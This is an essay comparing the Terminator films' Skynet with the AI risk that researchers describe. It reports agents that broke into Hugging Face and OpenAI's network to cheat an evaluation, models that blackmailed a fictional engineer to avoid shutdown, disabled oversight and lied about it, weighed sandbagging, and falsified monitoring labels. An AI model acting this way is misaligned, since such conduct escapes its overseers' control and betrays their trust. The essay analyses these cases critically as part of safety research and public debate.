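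Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported the motive in a headline on 21 July, writing that the models broke out "in order to cheat on an evaluation", so it was already public on 22 July. Other outlets used the more dramatic word "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI, whose announcement does not use the phrase. The word can describe minor incidents, though a reader who has just seen the word "Skynet" will probably imagine something worse. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who applies "rogue" to any agent that takes actions its instructions did not spell out. One example in the article is an assistant that was asked to book a gym class and also removed somebody else from the waiting list.

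Tuquero's fact-check has a section on whether the agents are conscious, which opens with the Skynet comparisons that people were making online. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said that agents go rogue for various reasons, "but sentience is not one of them", and called the debate about sentience a distraction. Russell compared the attack to losing to a chess program, which also just pursues its objective.

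The nickname is partly apt. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages in a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, dividing up the work. Some noted that breaking into another company was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. No human told them to do any of this, and anyone who had dismissed an AI breaking out of its confinement as a film plot was wrong. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", as did one of the independent investigators on the blog Planned Obsolescence, though how far it supports the wider argument about AI risk is a separate question.

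Kellman and Bahr, who reported the nickname for the Associated Press, open their article by saying that Cameron did warn us, but well into it they state that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". They also mention the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door. These seem a better comparison, because the velociraptors are hunting for food and have no plans for humanity, and much of the blame belongs to the people who built the park.

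Cameron has encouraged the link between his film and real AI. In a 2023 interview with the Canadian broadcaster CTV, he called the weaponisation of AI "the biggest danger" and said that there would be "no ability to de-escalate". In a 2024 video he said that the "Skynet problem" is "an actual thing". Judging by the interview, he mainly fears AI controlling weapons in a conflict too fast for people to calm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no weapons and were looking for test answers, so the day named after Cameron's invention isn't a very good example of what worries him.

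### Officials who cite films

Senior officers in the American military were using the film to talk about armed machines well before that interview. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered a question about unmanned vehicles at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings' transcript, *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), records him saying that the military could already build autonomous ones, and that this raised what he called the "terminator conundrum". The conundrum was what happens when a machine that can kill has an intelligence of its own, and how anybody would know "what's in the vehicle's mind".

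The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that sea mines already explode without a human choosing the moment. Selva replied that engineers write a mine's code, choose the sound that sets it off and test it, so they know what it will do, but a weapon that learns what a target looks like might surprise them. He was willing to let a weapon learn this and identify a target, but a human would have to decide whether to attack. His conundrum is about predictability and responsibility. The Terminator of the 1984 film is an odd symbol for it, because that machine does exactly what Skynet sent it to do.

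The name also draws attention to robots with guns and away from something that looks more like Skynet. A few minutes earlier, Selva and O'Hanlon had discussed how to protect the military's command networks, including the parts that matter for nuclear weapons. Selva said the networks should be able to react to outside attackers by themselves, and that this would require some artificial intelligence. He was not proposing to let a computer launch missiles, and had already said that only the president can release nuclear weapons. Still, a military network that acts without waiting for people is closer to the film's premise than a driverless truck is, and neither man mentioned the film at that point.

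Selva returned to the subject in August. He warned that another country might break a future agreement on autonomous weapons and build "something like a Terminator", a fighter with "no conscience". Garamone (2016), reporting for the Pentagon's news service, began the article with the plot about a defence network that becomes self-aware, but the remarks quoted in it are about who decides to kill, not about a self-aware network. Selva called leaving that decision to a machine a "bright line" that the United States would not cross.

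The film probably had little to do with where Selva drew the line. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016), a report of the August talk, says the military had "already decided" against fighting that way, and the Pentagon had had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Selva seems to have used the film to name a problem his colleagues were already working on.

Selva used the Terminator to argue for keeping a human in charge, but Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, used it to warn about falling behind. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) quotes Work asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and these turned out to make faster decisions, even bad ones. Reynolds calls such references "rhetorical repertoires", stock material that officials use to explain what is at stake.

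Reynolds thinks references to the Terminator do some harm. If people imagine that "they" have Terminators and "we" do not, faster development looks like the route to safety. The image also distracts from more mundane systems already in use, such as software that sorts intelligence data and informs decisions about targets. This is plausible, but Reynolds's evidence is mostly quotations, which show how officials talk but do not connect any particular weapon or order to a film.

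The Israeli program Lavender is a good example of what the Terminator image hides. According to an intelligence officer who spoke to the Associated Press, it gives people a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants. One Reddit user wrote that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name. But the Israeli military says that its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, together with senior officers. If so, the important questions are how often the scores are wrong and how carefully the analysts and officers check them. People who compare Lavender with Skynet, which needs nobody's approval, overlook both questions.

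In 2023 a different film appeared to have influenced the White House. On 30 October, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that President Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later Fortune (2023) quoted the same remark and wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden's executive order on AI.

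Reed did not say that the film inspired the policy, and the timing makes it unlikely. The film came out in July 2023. Biden had already met civil society groups about AI in San Francisco in June, and Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before anyone drafted the order, including two with the Cabinet and two with the president's science advisers. They attribute Biden's interest in labelling AI-generated material to fake pictures he had seen of himself and his dog, and to hearing software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The rule that leading developers must share their safety test results is easier to connect with the Entity, but nobody in the article does so. The film may still have had some influence, since an aide would be unlikely to tell a reporter that it had inspired the policy.

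*WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, is a much clearer case of a film influencing policy. After watching it, Ronald Reagan asked his most senior general whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought. That report led to a directive on computer security, which Reagan signed in 1984. Nobody has found a similar chain of events for Selva or Biden. Fiction seems to have given them vivid words and perhaps some extra worry.

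### Stories in the training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Its makers then train it to behave like a helpful assistant. The text used in the first stage, called pretraining, includes film plots and novels about murderous computers. A model that has learned from them how an AI typically behaves might behave that way itself when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Cameron's films would be only one source of the problem, because the text also includes research papers on AI safety, which describe treacherous machines in much more usable detail.

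The idea made the news in May 2026 because of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. A year earlier, its researchers had found in a test that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now wrote on X that it believed the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*). Leistner (2026) reported this under the headline *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*. Futurism accused the company of blaming humanity for its own product's faults.

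Anthropic accepts more of the blame in its technical account than in its post on X. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in the company's safety training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model handled a company's email by itself. They think the model fell back on pretraining in this unfamiliar situation and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. They say it "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs in such stories.

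To test this explanation, the researchers had an AI write fiction in which AIs behave well, and trained the model on these stories together with documents about the principles that Claude is supposed to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

This is good evidence that such material helps, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause. Training material without heroic machines also worked. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which an AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma, its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the one about blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. To find out whether the old stories were responsible, someone would have to train a model without them.

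Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four versions of a fairly small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed the roughly 9% of the pretraining text that was about AI or sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

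All four then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one of them the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The four versions chose the bad option this often:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the artificial documents | Other situations |
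|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports the worry, because the model made fewer bad choices when it had read very little about AI. The third row supports it less strongly. Adding millions of documents about bad AIs raised the share of bad choices by six points in the situations they described and had no effect in the others. A model that answered at random would choose the bad option 50% of the time, so a score of 51% looks more like chance than a preference for bad behaviour. The last row shows that adding good examples reduced bad choices far more than removing bad examples did.

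Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had been trained on material about good AIs. Surprisingly, the model that had been trained on extra material about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's earlier training included many examples of it. If they are right, keeping *The Terminator* out of the training data could be a mistake.

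The experiment had other limits. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between two written answers instead of acting. Because training is expensive, each version was trained only once, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment also did not isolate fiction. The filter removed news and research about AI along with text about HAL 9000, and the artificial documents included textbook chapters and research papers as well as plot summaries. The results therefore reflect writing about AI in general, and science fiction may account for a large or a small part of them.

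Although the question is not settled, Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They report that Opus 4.5 never resorts to blackmail in the test, but add that this does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed new cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. The students in Budapest could hardly think of a story about a well-behaved AI, but a group called Hyperstition has now supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of them, mainly for machines to read.

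OpenAI does not mention science fiction in its explanation of the Hugging Face incident. It says that attempts at elaborate cheating became more common while one of the models was in training, and that the training then reinforced them. This can happen to a program that was never trained on stories. OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing program from about ten years ago, which learned to collect points by hitting the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective". Those words have a long history in science fiction, but nobody has shown that the agents got them from there.

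## How Skynet compares with the danger researchers describe

Most people who warn that AI could destroy humanity don't expect it to happen the way it does in the *Terminator* films, and many of them are tired of the comparison. Their argument doesn't depend on robots or on an AI that hates people.

### The argument without the film

Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they can't be sure what goals it ends up with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes two ways this can go wrong. The developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from sensible rewards. Researchers trained an agent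 to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* compares AI agents to the popular image of a genie that grants wishes too literally, doing what you said and not what you meant. The coin-seeking agent did neither, because it had learned a different goal.

An agent that goes to the wrong place in a game harms nobody, but a far more capable one might do harm, because money, computing power, influence and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and credits it mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no fear of death.

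Finally, people may be unable to correct such a system. It could hide what it is doing, or copy itself to computers its developers can't reach. The safety report defines "loss of control" as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use it, and enough access to do damage.

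Many experts reject the argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun point out that humans got their survival instinct and urge to dominate from evolution, which machines have not been through. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to have instincts, but the example of the pi calculator doesn't assume that they do.

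A better objection is that a system may have a reason to do something and still not do it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that power can be useful for other goals, but they think whether a capable AI seeks it depends on the system and its constraints. The experiments don't settle the matter. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but the instruction more or less encouraged them to. According to the February 2026 safety report, AI agents also could not yet work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement soon became dated, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer cooperated for days.

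### Skynet on six points

| | Skynet | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Sees people as a threat | Indifferent to people, who may be in the way |
| Self-awareness | Arrives at 2:14 a.m. and sets off the war | Consciousness unnecessary; knowledge of its own situation useful |
| Bodies | Robots with guns | Unnecessary if it has access to networks, money or people |
| Speed | Nuclear attack at once, then decades of war | Sudden in some accounts, slow in others |
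| Number | One network in command | One system or many |
| Hostility | Open from the first attack | Probably hidden while people can still intervene |

Skynet's motive is closer to the researchers' account than its reputation suggests. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who takes AI risk seriously, complained about stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". The pseudonymous writer skluug (2022), in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, replied that the films contain no such loathing. Reese says Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second film, from 1991, it attacks when its makers try to shut it down, which is an example of instrumental convergence. skluug suspects people are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a program gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

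The first two films never show what Skynet wants to stay alive for. The machine researchers describe has some project of its own, and people might die because it wants their land or energy. A machine that was only frightened might leave us alone once we were harmless, but an indifferent one would have no reason to stop, because it would still want those resources.

The film is most misleading about self-awareness. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, because the harm it can do depends on its abilities, its permissions, the people using it and the safeguards around it. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a web page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares distinguish having experiences from being able to model oneself. They think a superintelligence would have to be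 very good at modeling itself but could probably work without having experiences, much as a robot arm works without blood.

The second kind of self-awareness already matters. During one test of OpenAI's model o3, its written reasoning included a suspicion that the task was a test and a question about whether to do badly on purpose. A system that can tell a test from real use can behave well only when tested. But this ability has improved gradually from one model to the next, whereas Skynet becomes self-aware at a specific minute.

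A computer that controls missiles doesn't need a body. The safety report focuses on a system's connections and permissions: whether it can run code, move money, open accounts or rent computers, and whether it works with something as important as a power grid. People can do physical work for it, either for pay or because they believe what they read.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the danger would develop and how many AI systems it would involve. Skynet is fairly close to the scenario associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a single system quickly becomes overwhelmingly capable. Others expect a slower process involving many systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both possibilities, and includes people passively handing over control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

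Skynet's open hostility is harder to defend as realistic. It goes to war as soon as its makers try to switch it off, whereas a cleverer Skynet would have pretended to cooperate until nobody could switch it off.

### Should anyone say "like the Terminator"?

Researchers and their allies have been telling the public to forget the film for years. In a 2018 interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky complained that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. Piper thought the films had damaged the field because anyone who pictures killer robots and a time traveller will find the idea ridiculous. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, said in its *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control "isn't about robots taking over" but about a gradual erosion of human oversight.

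skluug thinks this advice is a mistake. The essay reduces the case for worrying to two claims: that people may one day create an AI more powerful than they are, and that it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet. If an expert says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes a machine that wipes out humanity, the audience will be confused, or will suspect the expert of hiding something. People find the film silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and the expert has to defend that part anyway.

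The essay also gives an example of the advice backfiring. Dylan Matthews of Vox argued in an article that an AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator, drawing partly on a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek "influence". Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano later explained that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant, and that this part of his scenario "really is more like Terminator".

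Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper, took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He argues that the relevant part of the films is Skynet's decision to start a war, which happens offscreen and doesn't involve Schwarzenegger. He says researchers who are asked at a party whether their work is about the Terminator should answer "Basically!" and then explain that they aren't worried about androids with shotguns.

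The best objections came from readers, and skluug collected them in *followup on terminator*. One reader, Gavin, pointed out that the films place the danger in androids rather than in the intelligence, and that they show a long war between humans and robots. He thought we would lose instantly if a superintelligence wanted us gone. Another reader complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes they spend on it. skluug called the prominence of killer robots the most glaring hole in the original essay.

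Mauricio, another reader, was more concerned that engineers and officials, who are busy and often already sceptical, might decide that someone who mentions the film got the worry from it. After his comment, skluug withdrew the claim that denying the resemblance was "fundamentally dishonest", because how far one thing is "like" another is a matter of opinion. Aryeh Englander, however, reported that the comparison had never hurt his own explanations. He said most people easily set aside the time travel, and the film made the risk feel more real to them. He also admitted that he had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet before seeing *Terminator 2*, and was surprised by how reasonable the film was.

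These are impressions from a few people who explain AI risk to others. One reader suggested testing the different messages. The American experiment with pictures of Skynet comes closest to such a test, but it measured support for AI, not whether people understood the argument.

On accuracy alone, skluug seems to be mostly right about Skynet, and the readers mostly right about the films, which are largely about something else. "It's not like the Terminator" is also a poor message on its own, because people say it for opposite reasons and a listener can't tell whether to be reassured. Yudkowsky says it although he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. The linguist Emily Bender rejects the science-fiction picture because she thinks current AI has little in common with it. She is more concerned with immediate harms, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*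 (2026).

### A catastrophe with no war and no villain

Both sides of that argument mostly had in mind a machine that turns against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control even if no machine turns against anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they can't function without people, and that AI could remove that dependence.

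"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the economy. When it was written, about 60% of American GDP went to pay for labour, and consumer spending was about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and influence what companies produce by spending it. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, both wages and this influence shrink. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the change go along with it.

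States also come to need people less. A government that taxes AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which tend to be less answerable to their people because they hardly tax them. Rulers have also always needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, but AI could replace them. In culture, a belief that ruins the people who hold it has tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves could survive.

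The obvious remedies can make things worse. If the state taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the state no longer needs them and they rely on it completely.

In the milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich and comfortable but decide very little. In the absolute version, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In both versions, each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough, and there would be no Skynet to switch off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This already happens in financial panics, which nobody controls.

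This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and several of its steps are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment might well lead to strikes, bans or a slump, any of which could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country which holds back falls behind the others. People could also ask their obedient AI systems to help them keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list this as a possible remedy, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

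The loss of influence is more plausible than the extinction that Kulveit and colleagues think could follow. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and adapt. But a permanent loss of influence over the future would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

### The wrong signs and the right ones

Someone who learned about AI risk from the films would look out for a computer that claims to be conscious, robots with guns and an open attack. A claim to be conscious is poor evidence that an AI will turn against people, because chatbots are trained on human writing and can easily sound self-aware. Armed robots may be a bad idea for other reasons, but they can be perfectly obedient. An open attack would be real evidence, but it would probably come too late to be of much use.

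Researchers who study slower dangers suggest less dramatic signs to watch for. IST proposes a warning scale with five levels. At the third, several worrying signs may appear together, but people can still reverse the situation. At the fourth, they may no longer be able to, and the system may be hiding what it does. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow.

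The most plausible part of *Terminator 2* is a short speech about what happens before the war. Cyberdyne's computers take over the stealth bombers and fly them with "a perfect operational record". Congress then funds Skynet, and humans give up their part in strategic defence. A perfect record with bombers is weak evidence of how a much more capable system will behave with the whole arsenal, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it. Skynet's makers try to switch it off only after it frightens them, when it already controls the missiles.

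## Why a saviour who defeats the machines is a poor model

In the Terminator films, Skynet's makers try to shut it down too late, and three billion people die. But John Connor organises the survivors, and by 2029 they have almost won. This is a saviour plot, in which one person or a small band defeats the machines and rescues humanity. Few people would defend it as a forecast, but anyone who feels that we would somehow come through a terrible AI disaster is making much the same assumptions, most of which are doubtful.

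### What the resistance needs

John Connor's soldiers know who the enemy is because Skynet begins the war with a nuclear attack and then sends out robots with metal skulls. A more capable AI would probably hide any hostility while people could still stop it, or it might not be hostile at all. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will "have no idea what is happening anymore" because they no longer understand finance, politics or science. A resistance would then have no clear target to attack. Even a clumsy AI can escape notice for a while. OpenAI's staff saw traces of their agents' forbidden messages weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face but did not realise what they meant.

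Enough people also have to survive the first attack. This is perhaps the easiest condition to believe, since people live almost everywhere and are hard to wipe out. But the survivors may not be able to fight. *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes extinction from irrecoverable collapse. After a collapse, scattered groups without power stations or factories might live on for centuries without ever threatening the machines. In *Terminator Salvation*, by contrast, the resistance still has jets, helicopters and a submarine fourteen years after the bombs.

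For a saviour to win, the machine also has to fight badly. Skynet can build a time machine, but it mostly uses it to send one assassin at a time. A fortieth-anniversary article on the South African site Stuff notes how much Skynet stakes on erasing a single man from history. A superintelligence would presumably send more than one Terminator. Capable machines do make silly mistakes, though. The OpenAI agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that their version of the test didn't contain. People may well defeat an early AI that tries something before it is ready, but security staff would do it by cancelling passwords and shutting down servers, before anyone needed a resistance.

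Finally, the story requires an irreplaceable leader, since Skynet's plan makes sense only if nobody else could do John Connor's job. *Dark Fate* kills him and gives the job to Dani Ramos, a young woman from Mexico City, which seems to imply that John is replaceable but that humanity still needs a chosen leader. If humanity's survival did depend on one person, that would be a serious weakness for an enemy like Skynet to exploit.

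### Blowing up the laboratory

Sarah and Dyson have good reason to think that destroying Cyberdyne's work will stop Skynet. The company is copying a processor from the future, and no competitor has one.

Real developers have no such monopoly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If someone destroyed the leading company's work, the runner-up would probably reach the same point within a few months. The leading company would also still have staff who know how to repeat the work, and presumably some backups. Violence against individuals, such as the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is wrong in any case, and it does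 not stop the other developers.

The film-makers came round to this view in *Dark Fate*, where stopping Skynet only clears the way for Legion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development, because somebody somewhere will go ahead. This is a problem for legal bans too, as Bostrom acknowledged. He proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and funders would slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, for example by getting vaccines and sensors ready before biological weapons spread. Unlike blowing up a laboratory, this strategy doesn't depend on there being only one.

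### Reprogramming the Terminator

In *Terminator 2* the resistance has captured a Terminator and changed its mission. It protects John, stops killing people when he tells it to, and never gives him reason to doubt its loyalty. Curtin, in *Apocalypse Delayed*, notes that some viewers take this as an allegory showing that machines can do good as well as harm, although most remember the apocalypse. Stuff's article likens the film's "machine guardian" to claims that AI targeting is responsible because it could reduce collateral damage.

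Reprogramming a Terminator to be John Connor's bodyguard is fair enough as an allegory, but as a plan it requires two things that nobody can yet do reliably with advanced AI: give a system the goals you want, and check that it has them. This is the alignment problem. Developers do retrain their models, and it often helps. Training a model on Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs helped, but the model still resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests, which is far too often to trust it as a bodyguard. Even a rate of zero would be less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested.

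Amodei gave alignment and protecting the model from theft as the two main reasons for postponing the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. The company had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of both than it had at the time. Anthropic has full access to its own models and can study them in peace, whereas the resistance was working on somebody else's machine during a war.

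### Five conditions at 70%

The rescue doesn't require a friendly Terminator, since the first film has none. But people still have to recognise the enemy, enough of them have to survive, the machine has to fight badly, a leader has to emerge who can use its mistakes, and whatever the resistance destroys has to stay destroyed.

Suppose each of these is 70% likely, given that the ones before it have come true. The chance of all five is then

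0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The phrase "given that the ones before it have come true" matters, because the conditions are connected. If many people have survived, for instance, that may be because the machine fights badly. The 70% for each step already allows for such connections, so the calculation doesn't assume that the five are independent.

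| Chance of each condition | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

Even at 90% each, the rescue fails about two times in five.

A sceptic could object that almost any event looks unlikely if it is split into enough steps and each is given a modest probability. That is true, and it applies equally to the argument for AI catastrophe, which also has several steps. The 17% is the chance of this particular rescue, not of humanity's survival. People might never build such a machine, might build one that turns out to be harmless, or might notice the problem and fix it in time.

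The example does correct the common mistake of finding a story more likely because it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion and a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion explained the break and so made the whole sequence sound more plausible, just as John Connor makes human survival sound more plausible by explaining how it happens.

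### Why the heroes usually win

A film needs a character to follow and a fight that either side could win. *Terminator 2* would have no such fight if Skynet had killed everyone on 29 August 1997, or if a committee had refused to connect it to the missiles.

Bostrom thought fiction might distort our judgement of the future, and called this good-story bias. Much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. If that shapes their sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those feel familiar. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and without a successor. He thought such an extinction might be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". He advised treating boring futures as more probable than they seem and dramatic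 ones as less probable.

Bostrom's suspicion is reasonable, but he offered it tentatively, writing "suppose" and describing the evidence on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. Most of the students in Budapest did not expect an uprising, though they may have thought less carefully about how one would end. Researchers surveying film and public opinion have mostly asked whether people expect machines to take over, not who they think would win. We also can't infer from the bias how likely a boring future is to begin with, since plenty of boring predictions are also wrong.

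Yudkowsky also objects more broadly to using stories as evidence at all. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that somebody invented and selected for a story. It traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003; the essay that made it well known followed in 2007. Yudkowsky accepts that people don't believe the films, since nobody who had seen them hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997. But someone who responds to a mention of very intelligent AI with "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" is treating the film as a historical case.

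A forecaster can give a 30% chance to one outcome and 20% to another, but a screenwriter has to choose one, and chooses it because it works on the screen. Each such detail makes the scenario more specific, and ten yes-or-no details pick out one of 1,024 possible futures. Yudkowsky thinks such stories do the most damage before anyone has made a prediction. Somebody who starts from a war between humans and robots will ask who would win, and will probably not ask what sorts of artificial mind are possible, or what people could do beforehand to get a better one.

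His critics make the same charge against him. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that the book he wrote with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers vague theory and parables instead of evidence. Nearly every chapter is a story or opens with an allegory, and one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. Using a story to make an argument easier to follow isn't a fallacy, but Sable is no reason to believe that real AIs would behave the same way, and readers who find that part the most convincing should probably distrust their reaction. An AI that kills everyone is also a dramatic idea, so good-story bias could make the disaster, as well as the rescue, seem more likely than it is.

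### Second chances

The saviour plot puts the important decisions after the disaster. The authorities ignore the warnings, the disaster happens, and then a hero appears and people learn to fight. Time travel later gives them a second chance to act before the disaster.

In reality, humanity may not survive a catastrophe to learn from it. Bostrom wrote that existential risks differ from other risks partly because trial and error cannot work against them. Waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger was not an option, he argued, because the demonstration "might itself be the end". He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far. Even if most planets like ours lost their inhabitants early on, only people on the lucky ones would be able to look back on their history.

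Yudkowsky (2008) described a related mistake. When dams stop the ordinary floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare big flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses rise. People seem to treat the worst thing they have experienced as the worst that can happen, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

Bostrom's warning may be a little too strong for AI, because small demonstrations of the danger do happen. The break-in at Hugging Face was one, and nobody died. Developers can learn from such incidents by a kind of trial and error. But they might also conclude, as people living on flood plains do about small floods, that this is about as bad as AI accidents get.

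What would help is mostly unglamorous and has to be in place early. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the five elements that Amodei wants in American law:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the access of an employee
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance
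- measures to pace the development of the most advanced models

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei still considers halting progress altogether "infeasible and undesirable", and a critic could fairly say that two weeks is not long. None of the five would help John Connor fight the machines. Stuff's article ends with an appeal to all countries, including the United States and China, to cooperate on military AI.

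Nobody has shown that people who watch saviour plots care less about rules, so there is little reason to blame Hollywood for any neglect of such measures. Although people in France, India, Japan and the United States know the films as well as anyone, most of those surveyed wanted regulation of military AI.

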